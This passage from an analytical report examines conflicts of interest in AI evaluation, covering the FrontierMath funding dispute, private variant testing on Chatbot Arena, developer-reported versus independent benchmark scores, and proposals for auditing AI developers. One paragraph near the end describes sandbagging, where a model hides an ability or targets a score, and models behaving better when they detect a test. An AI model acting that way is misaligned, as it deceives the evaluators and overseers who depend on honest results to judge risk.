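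The chance of losing access seems to have been low in Anthropic's case. A review that METR (2026) published in May found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The company had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR access for the eleven-week study that August, and in October it announced that a METR team would have access similar to its employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

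However, one company's tolerance of criticism is limited evidence. Developers that would react badly may never invite a critical evaluator in, so there is no record of how they would react. Anthropic had also publicly promised in September to strengthen outside assessment, so dropping METR soon afterwards would have been embarrassing. Such promises protect evaluators by making it harder for a developer to withdraw their access.

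An evaluator can also protect itself by depending less on access. Buck Shlegeris says that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome for Redwood Research but would not threaten its existence. Working with several developers should similarly protect METR, as a large audit firm can withstand the loss of one client better than a small firm can.

Developers' control over access to private information can affect a report even when every statement in it is accurate. Companies are less willing to share this information if the evaluator will use it to rank them against competitors. Shlegeris notes that METR deliberately made it very hard to compare the four developers in its report. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it published. Readers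 learned about risks across the industry that they would not otherwise have known about, but a customer or regulator could not easily tell which company had the worst problems.

An evaluator could instead assume the worst whenever a company withholds something, so that a company with unusually bad practices doesn't benefit from hiding them. But these assumptions are often wrong. Shlegeris recalls that AI Lab Watch, a website that rated developers, initially gave Google a poor mark for security because the company had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible to them. Outsiders could not tell whether the low mark was unfair.

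### Why developers keep evidence confidential

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to show evaluators the evidence and let them publish their reasoned conclusions. The update says that evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet METR's team uses Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal systems, so it is hard to see how METR could be completely independent operationally.

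Anthropic said it made the November redactions to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This could be a safety reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risks of rapid progress. Withholding the information also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Either motive would lead to the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

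Developers also have to consider leaks, because every organisation that holds a company's secrets gives attackers another target. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies give evaluators only the information they need and protect training data and model weights. In August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

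These reasons justify hiding some evidence from the public, but not from every independent expert. A second evaluator could examine the same redacted material under the same confidentiality terms and say whether it agreed with the first. That would test the first evaluator's judgement without revealing anything to competitors. It would work only if the developer did not choose both evaluators.

### Political pressure on government evaluators

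A government evaluator doesn't need developers' money, but politicians control its budget and leadership. In the United States, the body that assesses new AI models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. In November 2026 ABC News, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

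The center was already weak. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of the center's parent institute has been acting director since. The center had also stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and Congress began asking why in August.

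Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Moving staff can also have an administrative purpose. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites an October report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, and that a White House official had mentioned coordination problems.

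These reports don't show that anyone changed a finding. But outsiders can't examine the findings of an evaluator that publishes nothing, and officials who saw a director lose his job within days have reason to be careful about what they write. Political pressure, like investors' pressure on a rating agency, is also hard to correct for because its direction varies. A government may want a lenient verdict on a domestic company and a harsh one on a foreign rival, and its wishes can change after an election.

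AI companies can also influence the budget of the agency that evaluates them. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US center more money and support. OpenAI may sincerely want a capable public evaluator, and more money would probably improve the center's work. But an agency that relies on the industry to argue for its budget has a reason to stay on good terms with those companies, even if no developer ever pays it.

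## Which findings carry over to AI evaluation

In credit ratings, drug trials, stock research and auditing, payment did the most harm when clients could replace the evaluator or hide unwelcome results, when the method left room for judgement, and when errors rarely came to light or had serious consequences. AI evaluations vary on all these points, so the findings apply to some much better than to others.

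### Five questions for each kind of evaluation

The table covers five questions about each kind of AI evaluation, including public leaderboards, where users vote for the better of two models.

| Kind of evaluation | Can the developer replace the evaluator? | Can it select which results appear? | How much discretion does scoring leave? | Will a later outcome expose an error? | Does anyone penalise an error? |
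|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmark | Only before release | Yes, in its own reports | Little, apart from the set-up | Usually, within months | Critics and the press |
| Public leaderboard | Hardly, while users follow it | Partly, by testing variants privately | None for the operator | Partly, as new votes arrive | Critics and the press |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Yes | Often | Some, in how hard to try | Sometimes | Rarely |
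| Test of behaviour | Yes | Often | A lot | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Review of safety practices | Yes | Partly, through redactions | A great deal | Perhaps never | Rarely |

Scoring a benchmark is mostly mechanical, but the tester still chooses the prompt, the computing power and the number of attempts. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) used many plausible prompts to test embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Most of the scores developers had reported were above the median of the results. The developers may have acted in good faith and reported the score from the prompt that had worked best during development. The effect is like that of rating shopping, in which an issuer chooses the agency that gives the best rating.

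A developer wants its model to score high in mathematics but low on tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. An evaluator can produce a low score just by not trying very hard. If it spends two days where a determined attacker would spend two months, it can truthfully report that it found no dangerous ability. Other testers may later find one and prove the evaluator wrong. But outsiders usually get only the released version, with its safeguards, so their failure to find one doesn't confirm the original result.

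Evaluators have more discretion in tests of behaviour, because they have to decide whether a model's odd action was deception or a mistake. An incident after release can count against a reassuring verdict, but an evaluator that called the behaviour rare can argue that the incident is consistent with its finding.

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that the danger from a developer's conflict of interest depends on how serious the risk is and on whether outsiders can verify the evaluation.

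### Scores that others can rerun and judgements that nobody can

Suppose a developer reports that its new model scores 80% on a public benchmark, but the true score is 70%. Soon after release, others can run the same benchmark and publish the lower score. A developer that expects this has little to gain from exaggerating, much like a stock analyst forecasting this year's earnings.

Suppose an evaluator puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year when it is really 1%. The chance of ten years passing without a catastrophe is 90% at the true rate and 99% at the evaluator's rate, so ten such years would be almost no evidence for either estimate. Even at the true rate, we would need to wait about 300 years for a 95% chance of seeing a catastrophe, and no AI model stays in use that long. Smaller incidents and near misses can provide some evidence earlier, but people can disagree about what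 they imply about the risk of a catastrophe.

If AI evaluation works like the other fields, payment should have little effect on benchmark scores that others will check, and more effect on judgements that a severe harm is unlikely. Nobody has yet tested this prediction on AI evaluators.

Rerunning a benchmark shows whether someone reported the score correctly, but not whether the score is meaningful. If the questions and answers have leaked into a model's training data, everyone who reruns the test will get the same inflated score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that such contamination increasingly affected a coding benchmark OpenAI had published. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) finds that leaks worsened sharply within a month and had spread to base models, the versions developers produce before further training. A developer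 can therefore gain from handling its training data carelessly, even if it reports every score honestly.

Keeping a test's questions secret reduces leaks but makes the test harder for outsiders to repeat, and it may not always make scores more useful. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of developers, evaluators and users. In the simulation, private questions narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The simulation can suggest what to look for, but it isn't evidence about real companies.

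### FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists mostly of unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to write the 300 core problems, and owns them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

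The contract also required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on December 20. That day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of its paper but didn't explain who owned the problems or could see the solutions. Those details came out the following month, after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement.

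More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and many hadn't known about OpenAI's role. They had signed confidentiality agreements to keep the problems from leaking, and some had assumed that no AI company would see the problems. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to the post, saying that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about OpenAI's role. He said OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems.

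Besiroglu also wrote that a set of problems OpenAI hadn't seen made independent checks possible. But Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said Epoch was still developing this set. He personally believed OpenAI's o3 score, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until running its own test.

A developer with access to the problems could benefit without training a model on them, by testing many versions of the model on the problems and keeping the changes that raised the score. OpenAI denied using the problems in this way for o3, but outsiders could not check.

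OpenAI had announced a score of over 25% for o3, when no other model scored more than about 2%. On April 18, 2025, Epoch published its own result for the released model, about 10% (dates from Crouse (2025), *OpenAI’s o3*). The gap is too large to be chance, since the standard errors are roughly 3 percentage points for OpenAI's 180-problem test and 2 for Epoch's 290-problem test.

However, the two tests differed. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said in December that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning a great deal of computing power for each problem. BusinessGhana reports that the version OpenAI tested also had more computing power than the one it released. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's. OpenAI may also have used better supporting software, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI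 said that the company had made the released model cheaper and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology.

The 25% was therefore probably a real result, but for a system that customers couldn't buy, so a reader who took it as a forecast of the released model's performance would have been badly misled. This resembles the drug trials that gave accurate results for a comparison that doctors didn't need.

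Epoch published an unwelcome score for a company that had funded the benchmark, under a contract that protected its right to do so. This counts in Epoch's favour, but is weak evidence that funding leaves evaluators unbiased, because a mathematics benchmark leaves little room for lenient scoring. The known harm was that, for two months, readers and contributors didn't know who owned the test.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. If the answer key was wrong for a third of the problems, a model that solved every one would have scored only about 67%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that an update that June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It also states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Independent testers using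 the old answer key would have repeated its errors, regardless of who paid them.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which a user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. On the scale such leaderboards usually use,

chance that model A wins = 1 ÷ [1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400)]

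A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points means winning about 51.6%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on about two million of these contests and found that some developers tested many variants of a model privately and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4 in 2025, or 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10 in the same period, while academic laboratories tested none.

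Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result, but the paper by Singh and colleagues gives inconsistent estimates of how much. In one place it reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and in another about 50 points from 20. They also submitted two identical copies of one model to the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

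Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than commercial rivals did.

The operators, now called Arena, replied that the simulated gain depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed among the variants. They estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in. They also said that any developer could test variants privately, and that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The scores of the identical copies differed by no more than the stated margins of error.

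A rough calculation supports the operators' figure. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest-scoring of 50 equally good models would typically score about 14 points too high. But the scores in Cohere's test had margins of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10, and the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points too high. Private testing could therefore have a large effect on a newly listed model's score, but very little once the model has received many votes after release.

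The larger gains come from real differences among variants, and the two sides disagree about whether those count as inflation. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the developer releases the model that won and if users at large want what Arena's voters want, but neither is certain. The version of Llama 4 that did well on the leaderboard wasn't the one Meta released, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts. A variant may also win because it suits the requests people make on Arena, without being better at other work.

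In response, the operators planned to say explicitly that every developer may test several variants, and to mark the models they had retired. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, the operators would label the winner's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. This addresses inflation from chance, because the new votes come after the winner is chosen. The plans didn't include Singh and colleagues' main recommendation to publish every variant's score, which would have let readers correct for the selection.

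Arena has since become a business that sells evaluations to companies it ranks. It launched its first paid service about four months before a funding round in January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*). By June the service's annualised revenue was $100 million (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). Users still cast the votes, so Arena can't simply award a customer a better score, but it decides how often each model appears, which models to retire and what developers may keep private. There is no evidence that it has used these decisions to favour customers.

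A business relationship can bias an evaluation even if everyone acts in good faith. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) considered firms that sell training data to developers and also rank those developers' models. They used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stand in for the staff of two such firms, trained one copy of a third model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, and had both stand-ins judge the two copies. Neither had anything to gain from the result, yet GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers 51% of the time, while Claude preferred it only 39% of the time. Real staff may have less distinctive tastes than two AI models, so the size of this effect may not carry over to them.

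### How developers' scores compare with independent ones

If developers inflate the scores they report, independent tests should give lower scores. Epoch AI compared reported and independent scores for one model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
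| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. Mistral hadn't published a score, so the table uses one from another tester that the company endorsed. Six of the other seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch found, and across all seven, the reported scores averaged 1.1 points higher. If higher and lower scores were equally likely, six or more of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time, so developers may tend to report slightly higher scores.

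Epoch's statistical test could easily have missed a bias of about one point. Its standard errors of 2 to 3 points probably reflect mainly the chance selection of questions, and both parties used the same questions. But a bias that small would hardly matter to most readers. The result fits the prediction that developers exaggerate little when others can easily check them, but it may not hold for tests that are harder to repeat.

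Some gaps are larger. Anthropic reported 65% on the same benchmark for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in prompts or other settings, but couldn't identify which ones because testers often don't publish them.

The broadest comparison from 2026 suggests that such checks are uncommon. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Different organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. The study doesn't report whether the developers' scores were higher, so these differences are evidence of poor comparability rather than of bias.

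Developers also documented their tests less thoroughly than outsiders did. For 180 pairings that both a developer and an outsider reported, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers supplied none. Others can still run the same questions, but if they get a lower score, they can't tell whether the developer exaggerated or used different settings.

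Reports on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, show a similar lack of checking. *The novelty exposed* (2026) finds that only 8 of 40 such reports included any outside evaluation. In 22 of them, the developers copied at least some rivals' scores from other reports, so a gap between two models' scores might come from differences in how they were tested rather than from the models themselves.

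These studies compare developers with outsiders, but no study has yet isolated how developer funding affects AI evaluators' verdicts. Dave and colleagues note that evaluators' independence is hard to study because it requires knowing what would have happened under other arrangements. Researchers could still run an experiment like the one Murrie ran on forensic psychologists. They could give many evaluators the same test records, tell half that the developer had hired them and the other half that a regulator had, and compare their conclusions.

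### Where the comparison breaks down

AI evaluators have far fewer potential clients than auditors or rating agencies, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. In the earlier example of DeAngelo's argument, an audit firm needed more than 100 other clients before it would lose money by indulging one. On the same figures, an AI evaluator with four other clients would expect to lose only 0.04 of a client by doing so. The evaluator therefore has to be deterred mainly by the risk to its standing with donors, governments and the public, rather than by the threat of losing clients that deters a large audit firm.

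The small number of evaluations also makes bias hard to measure. Researchers would need about 175 comparable verdicts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between paid and unpaid evaluators. The 75 system cards in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* contain about 166 outside evaluations altogether, which measure many different things.

AI products also change faster than most things experts judge. When Epoch published its score for o3, four months after OpenAI's announcement, newer OpenAI models already did better on the test. A correction may arrive when few people still care about the model, though it can show how far to trust the developer's next announcement.

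Some AI evaluators have a mission beyond revenue. METR and Apollo Research were founded to study dangers from AI, and their staff may be more willing than a commercial auditor's to give a verdict that loses them a client. But a mission can also cause bias. An evaluator whose donors worry about AI may attract more attention and money when it finds something alarming. The wish to keep access to a developer encourages milder findings, and readers cannot easily tell which influence is stronger in a given report.

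A model may also detect that it is being tested. Thurnherr and colleagues cite research on "sandbagging", in which people prompt or train a model to hide an ability or aim for a particular score. A model that behaves better when a task looks like a test could cause a similar error without anyone intending it. Evaluators can't make surprise visits like those in Gujarat, because a model has to read every test it takes. They can only disguise the test. If the disguise fails, paid and unpaid evaluators may both get the same reassuring result, and their agreement will wrongly look like evidence that the result is accurate.

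## How proposed rules for AI auditors compare with the evidence

Six AI companies have promised the US government that they will hire outside auditors, but the promise barely limits whom they may hire. Researchers, audit firms and legislators have proposed stricter rules. Most of the proposals borrow from finance or medicine, where experience gives some idea of which rules would work.

### What the White House accord leaves open

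On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have controls on its most advanced models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent directors that receives everyone's reports.

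In December the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire their auditors by December 31. They have until January 31, 2027 to set minimum standards for their controls, so an auditor may start work a month before there are standards to audit against. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

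Under the accord, the AI companies select and pay their own auditors. Listed companies do too, but their independent directors appoint the auditor and a public body inspects the audits. The accord's published terms let directors read the auditor's reports but do not give them the power to choose the auditor, and they include no inspection of the auditor's work. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding".

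Audit firms want more rules. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells assessments of AI systems. She points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore keep its promise even if its auditor agreed to a narrow scope or assessed controls the auditor had helped design. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of auditors' work. Another technology auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would also stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

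Both firms would profit from such rules, which would create demand for accredited auditors and keep out cheaper rivals. But the worry about undercutting is reasonable. In Gujarat, factories paid much less than an honest audit cost, and the regulator couldn't trust the reports.

### Disclosure, recusal and fixed pay

The most developed voluntary rules come from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. Its standard, AEF-1, states that the developer must not control the evaluator and that the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in the standard. Its checklist requires evaluators to report whether their staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but has no specific question about recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. During METR's study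 of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet METR could correctly answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source for this is METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required.

Another gap is that the clause on control covers only the developer under evaluation, so a competitor could control the evaluator as long as the evaluator disclosed the competitor's stake. In November 2026 OpenAI named the research company Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested in 2025, as one of its assessors. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but an evaluator partly owned by a competitor may have a reason to be harsh, and readers would need to know about the stake to adjust for bias in the right direction.

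Medicine has stricter rules than AEF-1 on past interests and ties to competitors. The journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months, and the main US heart associations treat ties to a competitor as relevant. AEF-1 could easily adopt both rules. Disclosure alone would still be a weak safeguard, because readers often overlook it or adjust for it by the wrong amount, and advisers may exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict.

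Recusal takes the conflicted person off the job, so it doesn't depend on readers to allow for the conflict. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, support it for anyone who owns shares in the evaluated company or has an immediate family member who does. But few people are qualified to evaluate advanced AI, and many of them work for the developers as staff or contractors, so strict recusal could exclude much of the available expertise. The heart associations compromise by letting an expert with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. An evaluation team could similarly consult a former employee of the developer and leave the conclusions to others.

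In September 2026 the forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which goes further than disclosure. It proposes that evaluators who work inside AI companies accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the company. The second condition could rule out many consultancies. Anthropic, for example, has a partnership with Accenture on evaluation, and any consultancy that also earns money from installing a developer's products would find the condition hard to meet.

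A ban on pay that depends on results would have removed one bad incentive from credit rating, where agencies typically earned their full fee only if they issued the rating. But it wouldn't remove the incentive to please a client in the hope of another contract. The forensic experts in Murrie's study gave offenders scores that favored the side that had hired them, even though their fees were fixed. The letter therefore also calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. Such funding addresses the risk of losing future work better than a fixed fee does, provided the developer can't choose whether to pay it.

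### Caps on revenue and waits between jobs

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, worry about assessors coming to rely on a single developer's contracts. An auditor with many clients can afford to lose one, so a regulator could cap the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from any one client.

Such a cap is awkward because there are few AI developers. An auditor that worked only for the accord's six signatories and earned the same amount from each would get 16.7% of its revenue from each, so a 15% cap would exclude it. A large accounting firm would meet the cap because most of its income comes from elsewhere. Arthur Andersen would also have met it, although Enron mattered far more to the partner in charge of its audit than to the firm. A cap would do more good if it also applied to individuals, so that nobody's pay or promotion depended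 on one developer.

Individual auditors may also hope to work for the developer later. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. Several co-authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. The rules would bind these employers, but a larger audit market would also benefit them.

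Research on stock analysts shows that career hopes can affect verdicts, since optimistic analysts were more likely to move to prestigious brokerages. This supports the concern behind a waiting period, but it doesn't show that one would solve the problem. An evaluator might still give friendly verdicts in the hope of being hired after a year's wait.

Recruits' knowledge would also go out of date quickly during a waiting period. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between a leading developer's models, so somebody who left a developer a year ago has missed about six releases. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are already developing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A narrower rule would lose less expertise. It would let new recruits start work at once on every company except their former employer,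 and require evaluators who began job talks with a developer to leave its evaluation immediately.

### Saying how much the auditor saw, and checking the auditor

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on what the company provides and examines the whole organisation rather than mainly one system. At the fourth level, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. The first level matches the best current practice. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon, but the top two aren't yet feasible.

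Levels would have given Wirecard's investors some warning, because EY would have had to show on a common scale how much it relied on the company's own documents.

However, AAA was also a level on a common scale, and rating agencies gave it to securities that didn't deserve it. An auditor eager to please the company it audits might likewise claim a higher level than its work supports. This should be easier to catch than an inflated credit rating, because the level describes what the auditor did. An inspector can read the file to see whether the auditor tested the model or accepted the company's word, but can't check in advance whether a bond will default.

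Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), that could revoke accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues would have it inspect some evaluations at random, along with the most consequential ones and those that attract credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusion lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense.

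Inspection has better evidence behind it than disclosure, caps or cooling-off periods, since auditors in many countries improved after their first PCAOB inspection. The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation outside the government, but that didn't protect it from the SEC's recent changes to its board and budget. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body that inspects AI auditors could also sit outside government to protect it from political changes, but secure funding and fixed terms for its members would probably matter more than its legal form.

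### A fund that chooses and pays the evaluators

Evaluators still depend on their clients even when they are inspected, but a common fund would end that dependence. In Kalkar and colleagues' version, the law would require developers to pay fees in advance. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would collect the fees, assign the evaluators and pay them.

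Evaluators would bid for each job with a plan that states the question, the model version and the evidence they need. A committee would first judge the bids on competence and security, then compare the prices of those that were good enough. The developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but couldn't pick a replacement. The administrator, who would not see the findings, would pay the evaluator for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever the results. Finding more faults would earn the evaluator nothing extra, which removes a reason to exaggerate.

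The proposal would pay evaluators from a common fund, as the successful experiment in Gujarat did, and would reserve money for repeat tests that neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto. The reserve matters because nobody knows how well a common fund works when there are no repeat tests.

Competitive bidding departs further from the experiment than it may seem. The committee could reward evaluators with a good record, which a lottery can't. But it would also become the client every evaluator wants to please, and if its members favoured alarming or reassuring reports, the evaluators would soon learn which. A lottery among all the bids that pass the competence test would avoid much of this pressure to please the committee.

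The cost should be manageable. Koivula and Tlaie, who proposed a similar fund in 2025, suggested that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, each company would pay between $10 million and $50 million, about what large US companies pay for their audits. But contributions to their fund would be voluntary at first, so a company that disliked the evaluators' reports could stop contributing. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board relies on Meta to add more money to the trust.

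Developers may object that an assigned evaluator would know less than one they had chosen and come to trust. Evidence from credit ratings gives this some support, since agencies paid by borrowers seem to have gained private information and predicted defaults better. But developers control information about AI models no matter who pays the evaluator, so the law can require access separately from payment. Under the proposal, an arbitrator would make binding decisions on disputes over access. An evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't obtain a pass by withholding documents. Assignments of several years would give evaluators time to learn how a company works.

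### Private verifiers with a government licence

Other proposals would let developers choose their evaluator, but only from organisations licensed by a government. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's "private governance". The state would set the required level of safety, and private verifiers would compete to certify that developers have reached it. Supporters argue that private experts understand AI better than legislators do, and that competition would push verifiers to keep their methods up to date.

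Competition among verifiers could make them more lenient, because a developer that wants a certificate can take its business to another verifier. Competition seems to have had this effect on garages that test cars, and on the two older rating agencies when Fitch gained market share.

Hadfield's answer is for the government to license the verifiers and hold them to account for safety. Licensing alone has a poor record. The agencies that gave AAA ratings to mortgage securities before 2008 had official designations, and the regulator's power to strike off dishonest auditors had achieved little in Gujarat. The threat of losing a licence is credible only if somebody checks enough of the work. If the government did the checking, it might still get most of the benefit of competition, because verifiers could compete on speed and technical skill.

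The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would have protected verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Such protection could make verifiers more lenient, because fear of lawsuits is one of the more likely reasons that company auditors resist their clients. It would also make people more willing to become verifiers, which matters while there are so few.

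In Connecticut's pilot programme, a certificate can help a company defend itself in court, which gives companies a reason to seek one. It also means that a refusal does more harm to the client, and rating agencies were most reluctant to downgrade borrowers when a downgrade would cost the borrower most.

### Compulsory insurance

A proposal in AI Frontiers would have governments require developers to buy liability insurance instead. The insurer would assess a developer's risks before setting a price, and would lose money if it judged them too leniently, whereas the other evaluators mainly risk their reputations.

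Some evidence from lending supports this, since banks with their own money at stake seem to have adjusted for inflated ratings. An insurer that passed most of its risk to others might be less careful.

Steam boilers are an encouraging precedent. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after an explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which later became the inspection group TÜV. But boiler accidents were local and fairly common, so inspectors could learn from them. Koivula and Tlaie expect advanced AI to be harder to insure because its risks may be global and affect many clients at once.

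Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion disaster. The fair premium, ignoring costs, is $10 million. An insurer that puts the chance at 0.1% will charge $1 million and lose $9 million a year on average. But it will probably go ten years without a claim, and the policy will look profitable during that time. The developer will also tend to buy from whichever insurer underestimates the risk most.

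The insurer's limited capital makes this worse. An insurer with only $200 million to pay claims can lose no more than that, so a premium of $2 million is enough for its owners. The victims would bear the rest of the loss. Regulators can reduce this problem by making insurers hold more capital, but premiums would rise and some insurers would leave the market. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have already asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies.

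Supporters of insurance can fairly reply that evaluators of rare disasters lack data no matter who employs them, and that insurers at least have a reason to look for it. Insurance is probably most useful for harms that happen often enough for insurers to learn from them, such as AI agents breaking into other companies' computers. For catastrophes, it could supplement a technical evaluation but not replace it.

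### Government evaluators

A government can order a developer to provide access, and government evaluators don't depend on the developer for future contracts. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

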